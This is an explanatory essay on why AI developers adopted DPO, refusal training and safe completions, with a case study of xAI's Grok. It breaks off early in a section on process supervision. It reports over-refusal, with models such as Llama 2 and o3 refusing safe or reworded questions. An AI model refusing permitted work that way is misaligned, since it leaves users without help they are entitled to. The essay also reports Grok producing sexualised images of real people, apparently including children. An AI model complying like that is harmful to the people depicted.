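The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of its scores. Training on it fits a reward to the comparisons and moves the model towards the best policy for that reward in the same step.

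This example uses one preference pair with β = 0.1. The log-probability of a long answer is a large negative number because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens.

| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as SFT model) | −40 | −38 | 0.69 |
| After some training | −38 | −43 | 0.40 |
| Another possible outcome | −43 | −48 | 0.40 |

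At the start both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. In the second row the log ratio has risen by 2 for the preferred answer and fallen by 5 for the rejected one, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × (2 + 5)) = −log σ(0.7) = 0.40. The pair also has less influence on the model's update, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model ranks it, and that weight has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−0.7), about 0.33.

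The third row has the same loss, yet the preferred answer has become 20 times less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones no rater saw.

### What a developer no longer has to build

DPO needs only two of the four networks that PPO runs: the model in training and the frozen SFT copy. Nathan Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that a developer can halve peak memory by running the frozen copy over the dataset once beforehand and storing its log-probabilities. Lambert helped build several of the best-known models trained with DPO.

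The bigger saving is that the model doesn't have to generate text during training. PPO has to stop at each round while the model generates new answers and the reward model scores them. DPO trains on a fixed file of comparisons, just as SFT trains on a fixed file of examples. A standard fine-tuning program already computes the log-probabilities that DPO needs, so adding DPO takes little code. *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that adding it to the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library took four to six lines for the loss and some changes to logging.

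DPO still needs comparisons, and in OpenAI's original pipeline human work probably cost more than computing. The method alone therefore reduces the engineering skill and GPU time needed, but not the cost of data. Developers cut that cost separately by having a strong model do the rating.

### Five months from the paper to a good model

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, when many groups outside the big companies were trying to reproduce RLHF and mostly failing. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 picked the DPO model's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, the team tried a PPO-trained model from a well-known source but could not get it to beat the base model they had used to train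 DPO, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. These results were encouraging, but they didn't show how a well-tuned PPO run on a larger model would have done.

The DPO code was usable that summer, but in *Lecture 6* Lambert recalls that people took until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings. The main missing setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. The rate that worked was 5 × 10^−7, about 600 times lower than a common default and so low that many practitioners would have taken it for a mistake.

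The first prominent use of direct preference optimisation was in Zephyr, a model that a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe that needed no human raters. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. They paired the top-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random. Each training run typically took 2 to 4 hours on 16 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that the Allen Institute assumed for Olmo 3, a four-hour run would cost $128.

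On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained with RLHF on over a million human comparisons, scored 6.86. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO on AI feedback, scored 6.19. These scores probably overstate Zephyr's quality, because GPT-4 rated its training data and also graded the test. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and code, and Tunstall and colleagues had trained it only to be helpful, leaving safety for later work. Still, DPO gave a large improvement over SFT alone for very little money.

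The Allen Institute for AI followed in November with Tülu 2, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). The team applied Zephyr's settings to a 70-billion-parameter model, and the first full run worked, which Lambert said had never happened to him before. The win rate on a similar GPT-4-graded test rose by 5 points in the first pass through the data and 4 in the second.

The delay shows that fit depends on know-how as well as code. DPO needed hardly any new code in May 2023, but it needed a setting that nobody had found. Once the Zephyr team had published a working recipe, another group could adopt DPO at ten times the scale almost by copying it. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that the breakthroughs came from the data and the search for settings, and that it seemed partly chance that the successful models had used DPO. He thought the simple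 implementation had helped. Simplicity probably did make success with DPO more likely, because a method that costs about a hundred dollars a run gets many more attempts than one that needs a cluster and a specialist.

### Why Meta switched

Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 is the most telling adoption because Meta already had people who could make PPO work, having used reinforcement learning on Llama 2. In July 2024, it reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it had trained the new models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, using SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It said that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". Meta listed managing complexity as one of its three priorities, alongside data and scale, and kept to a standard network design for the same reason.

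That is the fit explanation in a developer's own words. But Meta also said that it had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. If Meta is right, DPO also had the higher payoff, and either explanation could account for its adoption.

Meta's pipeline was also more complex than the label suggests. The company still trained a reward model on human comparisons, and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt as examples for SFT. It did this in six rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. DPO replaced little besides the PPO loop. With the plain DPO loss, the model sometimes repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, so Meta left formatting tokens out of the calculation. It also added a term that rewards the model for predicting the preferred answer, partly to prevent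 the fall in probability shown in the last row of the table above. Meta's learning rate was 10^−5, twenty times Zephyr's, so the setting that the field had spent months finding was not universal.

### DPO against PPO on the same data

Meta gave no figures for its comparison with PPO. Two studies from 2024 did, and both came out in PPO's favour.

The more controlled of the two is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). Several of them had worked on Tülu 2, so they had no obvious reason to prefer PPO. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model before its preference stage. On each of five datasets, they trained it with DPO and with PPO, using the same comparisons for both and at most 60,908 of them. They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. PPO scored higher on all five datasets,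 by 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points on code, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, all with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the starting model had scored 56.8. So the wrong comparisons made the model worse than no preference training at all. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, DPO reached 61.0 and PPO 62.2:

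(61.0 − 56.8) / (62.2 − 56.8) ≈ 78%

DPO delivered nearly four-fifths of PPO's improvement. A small team with only a month would usually do better to use DPO and spend the time on data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO's lead over DPO was larger on harder tasks. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained each way for ordinary dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the PPO version's answer 42% of the time and the DPO version's 30%, and called the rest ties. On competitive programming, DPO made the model substantially worse. The first results column below gives the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. The second gives the share solved by at least one of 10 programs, selected from 1,000 per problem using the public tests.

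| Training of Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | – | 0.0% |
| DPO on fresh, relabelled answers | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model produced meaningless snippets. Part of PPO's advantage here came from the task. The reward was whether a program passed its tests, which PPO can use directly but DPO has to turn into preference pairs. The result is therefore better evidence about training on checkable tasks than about learning human preferences.

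Xu and colleagues also showed why the two methods can produce different models despite sharing an objective. In their example, there are three possible answers. The SFT model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, so a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time counts as optimal. PPO would never produce that model, because the drift penalty on an answer that the SFT model never gives is infinite. The derivation of DPO is correct, but it guarantees the same result as RLHF only if the comparisons cover the answers that the model might give.

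This makes DPO sensitive to the match between its data and its starting model. In a test on safety data, DPO produced safe answers only 55% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, and 72% after extra fine-tuning on safe answers from the same dataset. PPO exceeded 99% from either starting model.

PPO, by contrast, was sensitive to the skill of the people running it, and a first attempt could make it look useless for code. With a small batch size and no refinements, it cut Code Llama's score on the introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

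Meta's result and the two studies can therefore both be right. A company on a deadline compares the versions of each method that it can get working, and with a 405-billion-parameter model it can make few attempts at tuning PPO. DPO may have performed better at Meta because it was easier to run well. If so, its better performance came partly from how easily it fits into training. This is a guess, since Meta did not say how much effort went into its PPO runs, but it would explain why a well-resourced company reported the opposite of what the controlled studies found.

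### SLiC-HF, the simple method that did not spread

If ease of use were enough, DPO should have had a rival. Earlier in May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had proposed another way to learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning. They worked at Google, and their loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first part raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's until the gap between them reaches a margin δ. The second part, weighted by λ, is ordinary fine-tuning on an example answer y_ref, which keeps the model close to where it began.

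SLiC-HF's savings were much like DPO's. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the PPO setup OpenAI had used for summaries held four times as many parameters in memory during training as SLiC-HF and updated twice as many at each step. They judged the simplest version of SLiC-HF, which trains directly on existing comparisons, almost as easy to run as fine-tuning. A second version, which used a 770-million-parameter model and a larger one to rank its answers, beat OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of human comparisons, but the two were about level after accounting for length.

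Yet developers took up DPO, and SLiC-HF did not catch on. Lambert attributes this to a combination of factors and adds that it is always tricky to work out why a research method spreads. Two likely factors concern how well SLiC-HF worked. With the direct version, summaries kept getting longer during training without levelling off. The version that behaved well lost much of the simplicity because it needed a separate ranking model and about 800,000 sampled answers. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) also tested both losses on the same comparisons, and DPO beat direct SLiC on one task by 24.0% to 15.7% in an automatic side-by-side test. Most of the difference seems to come from DPO's use of the SFT model as a reference point, since SLiC's loss performed about as well as DPO's when given the same one.

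Timing and tools may have mattered as much. Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on one summarising task, using Google's T5 models and training framework. Zephyr's team used a DPO implementation in TRL, an open library that many small developers already had, and published their code and settings. After that, a newcomer choosing between the two methods would have found a working recipe only for DPO. So a simple loss is not enough to win adoption, but we can't tell from SLiC-HF whether DPO won because of better quality or because it had an early success that everyone else could copy.

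### After reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have added reinforcement learning, mostly to train reasoning models, which should weaken the case for DPO. DPO's main attraction was that developers didn't have to set up a loop in which the model writes answers and a program scores them. Developers that train reasoning models already have that loop, so going back to RLHF mostly means training a reward model and adding it to the loop.

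The reinforcement learning loop is also becoming more efficient. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how these training systems are run, cites several 2026 papers on moving updated weights between machines, reusing computation across answers that begin the same way, and sampling at lower numerical precision. Much of this work aims to speed up the slow generation step that DPO let developers avoid. Lambert predicts in his book that investment in reasoning models will bring developers back to reinforcement learning for preferences, and that better infrastructure will secure its lead over DPO.

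Despite this, DPO remains in use among developers who publish their methods. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Olmo 3 kept that order a year later. In his lecture from a 2026 course, Lambert lists three more users from the second half of 2025. Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 used DPO on worked reasoning, Liquid AI's LFM2 used a variant before its final reinforcement learning stage, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related loss.

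One reason is that data for DPO became even easier to produce. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently found the same shortcut. They take the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Nobody has to compare the answers, because the larger model's is nearly always better. Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes like these, which draw heavily on other models' outputs, and may add less in cleaner ones. He also values DPO because it lets a team test a new dataset quickly.

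Closed developers are harder to judge because they publish so little. In November 2023 Lambert had not heard of any commercial API model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. He understood from many conversations that the leading RLHF teams deliberately trained the reward model separately from the language model. Xu and colleagues likewise wrote that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. Lambert has since written in his book that leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively, but has also asked in a lecture why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier. He answers that most labs have the engineers to use methods that can reach higher performance, and that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

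OpenAI sells DPO as a service. For *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers used the service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs, a job far too small to justify setting up reinforcement learning. This isn't evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models, but it suggests that the company considers DPO a good fit for customers with a small dataset and no training team.

Reasoning models can't be the original reason closed developers passed over DPO, because Lambert described their reluctance a year before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic had working RLHF pipelines when the DPO paper came out. Switching to DPO would have saved them much less work than it saved a newcomer, and the later studies suggest it would have made their models slightly worse. Under both explanations, we would expect them to keep what they had, so their choice is weak evidence for either.

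The developers without such a pipeline are more informative. For them, PPO produced slightly better models but took much more skill and time, so they mostly chose DPO. Ease of fit explains that choice, but it less clearly explains why they did preference training at all, since stopping after SFT would have been easier still. They went further because Zephyr had shown how much a few hours of computing could improve a model.

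## Refusal training: easy to add, uncertain value to customers

Nearly every large developer now trains its chatbots to decline some requests, although few people choose a chatbot because it refuses requests. The training is easy to add, since it mostly puts new data through the stages that developers already run for SFT and RLHF. That ease made refusals possible for every developer, but developers seem to have wanted them mainly because of what might happen without them. Wide adoption is therefore weaker evidence for the fit explanation than it first appears, even though high fit with low payoff is one of the mixed cells. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, could have trained refusals as easily as its rivals, but it loosened its limits on sexual content to attract users, then put some of them back within two weeks of the first government complaints.

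### The decision InstructGPT left open

RLHF does not produce refusals unless someone decides to reward them. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT write harmful text if a user asked for it. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. In their final evaluations, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But doing the same for harmlessness in training would have required difficult decisions about what to decline, and they left those to later work. The same text can be harmful in one product and useful in another. For example, a company building a filter for abusive messages needs abusive messages to train it on.

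Ouyang and colleagues expected their existing techniques to work for refusals too. OpenAI was more cautious in its January 2022 announcement, where it called reliable refusal an open research problem. In the meantime, it relied on safeguards outside the model: reviewing customers' applications before they went live, providing filters for unsafe output and monitoring for misuse.

ChatGPT did decline some harmful requests when it came out ten months later, possibly because the audience had changed. OpenAI could review a business's application in advance, but it couldn't vet millions of people typing whatever they liked into a free website.

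### What each method adds to training

The simplest method is to add refusals to the SFT data, which requires no new code if a developer already runs SFT. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning set, made Meta's LLaMA substantially safer. When they added too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones.

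Refusal training extends the preference comparisons. In early 2022, Anthropic asked contractors to provoke its model into harmful answers and mark which of two answers was worse. It trained on these comparisons together with others about helpfulness. This adds human work to an existing training stage. The two sets of comparisons also conflict, because the safest answer to a difficult question is often evasive and therefore less helpful.

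Meta dealt with that conflict in Llama 2 by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If R_h and R_s are their scores for an answer, between 0 and 1, the reward in reinforcement learning was

R = R_s if the prompt was marked as safety-related or R_s < 0.15, and R = R_h otherwise.

An answer to an ordinary cooking question with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.8 therefore earned 0.8. If the same answer had a safety score of 0.1, it earned 0.1, regardless of its helpfulness score. Meta had to collect safety comparisons, train a second reward model on them, and run that model on every sampled answer. It also tested the effect of adding safety data, from no examples to about 100,000, alongside 900,000 examples about helpfulness. Safety scores rose, and average helpfulness stayed about the same.

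Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaced the human safety labels with a model's own judgements. It starts from a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle drawn from a written list (the constitution), and rewrites it.
2. Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the better one according to a principle.
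4. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons about helpfulness, then runs reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

Anthropic made about 183,000 safety comparisons this way and used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The method adds a list of principles and a lot of text generation, but it removes most of the labelling. Anthropic also wanted to fix the evasiveness, so it aimed for a model that explains its objections when it declines.

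OpenAI's rule-based rewards, developed for GPT-4, give finer control over the wording of a refusal. A language model estimates the probability φ_i that an answer fits each of several short descriptions, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". The reward is then

R = R_RM + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_RM is the ordinary reward model's score and w_i is the weight on each description. When a request calls for a refusal, a short apology can add to the reward and a lecture can subtract from it. If the policy changes, OpenAI can edit the descriptions without paying for a new set of comparisons. Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that the method scored 97.1 on a measure combining safe answers with the avoidance of false refusals, against 91.7 for training on human feedback.

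OpenAI used another method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models o1 and o3. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, then records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy, and follows this with reinforcement learning. The method suits developers that already train reasoning models and would make little sense for others.

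Refusal training is easy to add because all of these methods fit into SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning. But ease of fit explains the later ones less well. If developers had wanted only the easiest option, they could have stopped at a few hundred examples. They kept working on better refusals, and much of that engineering time went into reducing the harm that crude refusals did to the product.

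### What refusals cost the product

Over-refusal is the easiest part of that harm to measure. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2's largest chat model, with Meta's standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%, so over half of the full refusals came from a paragraph of text that anyone could delete. GPT-4 fully refused about 6%.

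These questions were chosen to cause mistakes, and real users ask few like them. Meta reported that Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, or one in 2,000, which the average customer would hardly notice. A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer testing a network's security would be refused much more often, and may be worth more to the developer than the average customer.

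Developers have acted as if false refusals bother customers. Anthropic reported that false refusals on XSTest fell from 35% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus, and when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it advertised 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than in the previous model. Companies usually advertise this kind of improvement only when customers have complained.

Stefan Pasch's 2025 analysis of nearly 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, also found that refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. The gap was smaller when the request was plainly sensitive or when the model gave a longer explanation. Voters on a free website aren't the businesses that pay for most of a developer's API traffic, but their votes are about the most direct evidence available of what users prefer.

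Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* compares how DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals did in the market. The safeguards interfered with some legitimate uses, but Leike called the link between these safeguards and DALL·E 2's lower use "only correlation", and the products differed in other large ways. From August 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, while OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 until late September. Many of DALL·E 2's restrictions also came from filtered training images and blocked prompts. So even if its safeguards did lose OpenAI customers, that would be evidence about restrictions in general more than about refusal training.

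### Who would pay for a model that refuses

The commercial case for refusals depends mostly on people other than the user. A bank doesn't want the chatbot on its website to write pornography, even if a customer asks for it. There is some evidence that businesses will pay to prevent this: Amazon, which sells access to many companies' models, charges separately for content filters, based on how much text they check. But the business chooses what those filters block. Demand for them shows that businesses want control over a chatbot's output, and refusals built in by the developer may give them less of it. For example, a firm that moderates abusive posts would find it a nuisance if the model refused to process them.

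Sellers say that safety attracts business customers, and they may be right, but their definition of safety usually includes reliability, privacy and resistance to manipulation as well as refusals. To measure the commercial value of refusals alone, a developer would have to offer customers two versions of the same model that differed only in which requests they refused, and compare sales. No large developer has published such a comparison.

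Reputational harm is easier to document than value to customers. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Developers of public chatbots have known about that kind of failure since then. But Tay was an experiment with little revenue to lose, so we can't use it to estimate how much a scandal would cost an established product.

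Developers that don't train refusals face more legal risk as more of their competitors adopt them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a court complaint accusing xAI of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails". A plaintiff can only make that argument once there is an industry standard, so the first developer to train refusals got no legal protection of this kind. Once every other developer trains refusals, a plaintiff can cite all of them against the one that doesn't. Adoption by some developers can therefore raise the payoff of refusal training for the rest, even if customers never come to like refusals.

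### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced much of its refusal training with what it calls safe completions. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the problem with refusal training using a question about fireworks, which asks for the current, battery type, wire length and resistance needed to ignite a small charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3 judged the question innocent and gave all the figures. When the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 replied only that it couldn't help. Refusal training had taught the model to judge the user's intentions, which it often can't know, rather than the danger of the answer.

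The new method changes the examples and the reward. In SFT, the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

The table applies this to four possible answers to the fireworks question, with made-up scores.

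| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| General advice with a few risky details | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No figures, but the safety standards to follow and a checklist for suppliers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model gets no reward for a clearly dangerous answer, even a useful one, and little for a safe but curt refusal. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative, so the model can still earn a high reward when it has to decline. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match this reward. Whether the model could answer used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice for a crime, and now depends on whether the answer would make the crime materially easier. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview, but a user who says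 they intend to blow up a building still gets a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completions made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear. Safety was about the same when the purpose was plainly innocent or plainly malicious, except for a small decline on malicious requests about crime. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher. Much of that increase comes from how the scale works, since it gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3.

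The human ratings are better evidence of what people want. Reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also clearly preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. GPT-5's lead over o3 was similar, though those two models differ in many other ways.

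The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grading model put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in its two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI gave both safety and usefulness as its reasons. Yuan and colleagues begin with the brittleness of refusals, which is a safety problem, and then complain that the old policy "shortchanges" newer models by not letting them give general information. OpenAI's public announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, says that a model could be safe by refusing everything and that the challenge is to improve safety and usefulness together. The fireworks example suggests that safety was more than a pretext, because GPT-5 withholds figures that o3 gave, even though this makes it less useful to a hobbyist setting up a legitimate display.

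The change kept OpenAI's sequence of training stages and produced results that reviewers liked better, so this case doesn't show whether ease of fit or commercial payoff led OpenAI to adopt it. It does show that bare refusals had made OpenAI's models somewhat less useful without making them safer. Other researchers have since worked on the same problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing what the model will and won't do.

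### xAI and the price of fewer restrictions

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted its chatbot, Grok, as an edgier alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on documents and information from more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. During 2025 Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to it. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By that summer it had dropped the rule for some teams, and it released companion characters instructed to be sexual and possessive.

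Ease of fit can't explain this. xAI had hundreds of people labelling Grok's outputs, and they could have labelled examples of refusals. Instead, the company asked them to sign a waiver about disturbing content and had some of them work on explicit material. xAI may have lacked the staff to do refusals well, since its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, but it also chose how many people to hire.

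Users had been asking Grok to undress people in pictures since at least the spring of 2025, and one worker on its image generator estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them, and the practice spread widely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that people could use the tools to make illegal images of this kind.

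Grok's usage rose during the backlash over its sexualized images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows its share of daily users rising from 12% to 15.2%. Another firm, Sensor Tower, reported that downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* noted that the app was rising in both stores while critics called for its removal and complained that Apple and Google had removed other apps for less.

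Grok was growing before the scandal, so the images don't account for all of the January increase. According to the Reuters figures, its US share rose by 12.1 points over the previous 11 months, an average of 1.1 points a month, and then by 3.8 points in January. The scandal also gave Grok a great deal of free publicity, and the editing tools had only just reached everyone on X. Nobody can say how many of the new users came for sexual images, but customers didn't punish Grok that month for having too few restrictions.

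The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists governments' responses. On 2 January, India sent X a formal notice demanding that it remove the images and report back within 72 hours. Around 9 January, xAI imposed its first restrictions, limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Fortune (2026) reported three days later that Grok still seemed to be producing thousands of sexualised images. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines went on to block Grok temporarily. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's governor and attorney general demanded answers on 14 January.

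The same day, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and the Philippines agreed to do so once xAI, Grok's developer, promised to remove the editing tools. xAI also began advertising for more safety staff.

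It is unclear how much of this involved training the model. Blocking a feature by location happens outside the model, and Musk's statement that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" could describe either a trained refusal or a filter. So the case is better evidence about why a company restricts its product than about which technique it uses.

The timing and the geography both suggest that governments were the reason. Refusals were no easier to add on 14 January than two weeks earlier, and usage was rising, so neither ease of adding them nor customers' tastes can explain the change. X also blocked the images only where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. Customers would have had little reason to want the images blocked in only some countries, and neither would any advertisers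 or investors who complained in private.

This kind of pressure has gaps. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law did not cover it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October and had been narrowed to illegal content. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. xAI changed its product long before any of these regulators had fined it.

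### Why avoided losses are a slippery kind of payoff

Fines, blocked markets and bad press cost money, so a company that adds refusals to avoid them is often protecting its revenue. But if avoiding any possible scandal counts as a commercial payoff, then commercial payoff can explain any decision.

Suppose looser limits would bring a company $50 million in extra revenue, and a scandal would cost it $400 million. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, the expected loss is $40 million and the company should loosen its limits. If the chance is 15%, the expected loss is $60 million and it should keep them. Nobody can estimate the chance of a scandal that precisely, so a defender of the payoff explanation can assume 15% to explain OpenAI's caution and 10% to explain xAI's lack of it. No decision by either company could then count against the explanation.

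Avoided loss becomes testable as a motive if we count only losses for which there is evidence from before the decision, and say in advance who would impose them. By that standard, xAI's behaviour in December counts against it. X's own staff had warned xAI about images that might break the law, but xAI released the tools to everyone anyway. It added its first restrictions only after governments had begun to complain, and stricter ones only after some had blocked Grok or opened investigations. Musk may have weighed the risk and thought it worth taking, but we would need a document or a witness to show that.

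Small companies and research teams can add refusals as easily as large developers can, but they have much less to lose from a scandal. If ease of fit drives adoption, we'd expect them to add refusals anyway, but if exposure to scandal drives it, we'd expect many not to bother. Hugging Face's team trained Zephyr only to be helpful, and the French start-up Mistral released its first chat model in September 2023 with a note that it had no moderation mechanisms. Both were demonstrations rather than consumer products, so they are only modest evidence for the exposure explanation.

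Outside pressure also explains only part of the adoption. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to train refusals in 2022, and both had researchers who wanted to prevent harm for its own sake. The two companies probably adopted refusals early because of that concern and worry about their reputations, and refusal training fit easily into their existing training. For the large developers that followed, including Meta, an established method and their competitors' example made refusals easier to add and riskier to leave out.

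The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. If xAI is responding mainly to legal pressure, Grok should become stricter in Europe and stay looser wherever the law allows. If xAI now believes restrictions are good for business, it should apply the same rules to its American users, who could still make these images in January.

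## Process supervision: a predicted payoff that did not bring wide adoption

In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI suggested that process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning, might spread because it made models better at mathematics as well as safer. It has not become standard. Developers who publish their methods now train reasoning models mostly on whether the final answer is right, which a computer can check with very little effort. On balance, the case modestly favours the payoff explanation. Process supervision had a measured payoff and was awkward to add, which fits the other explanation, but much of that payoff disappeared when training on final answers arrived. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek later wanted to train on proofs, which have no final answer to check, it put great effort into rewarding good reasoning.

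### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose a box holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red, and a model has to work out what fraction are red. It writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
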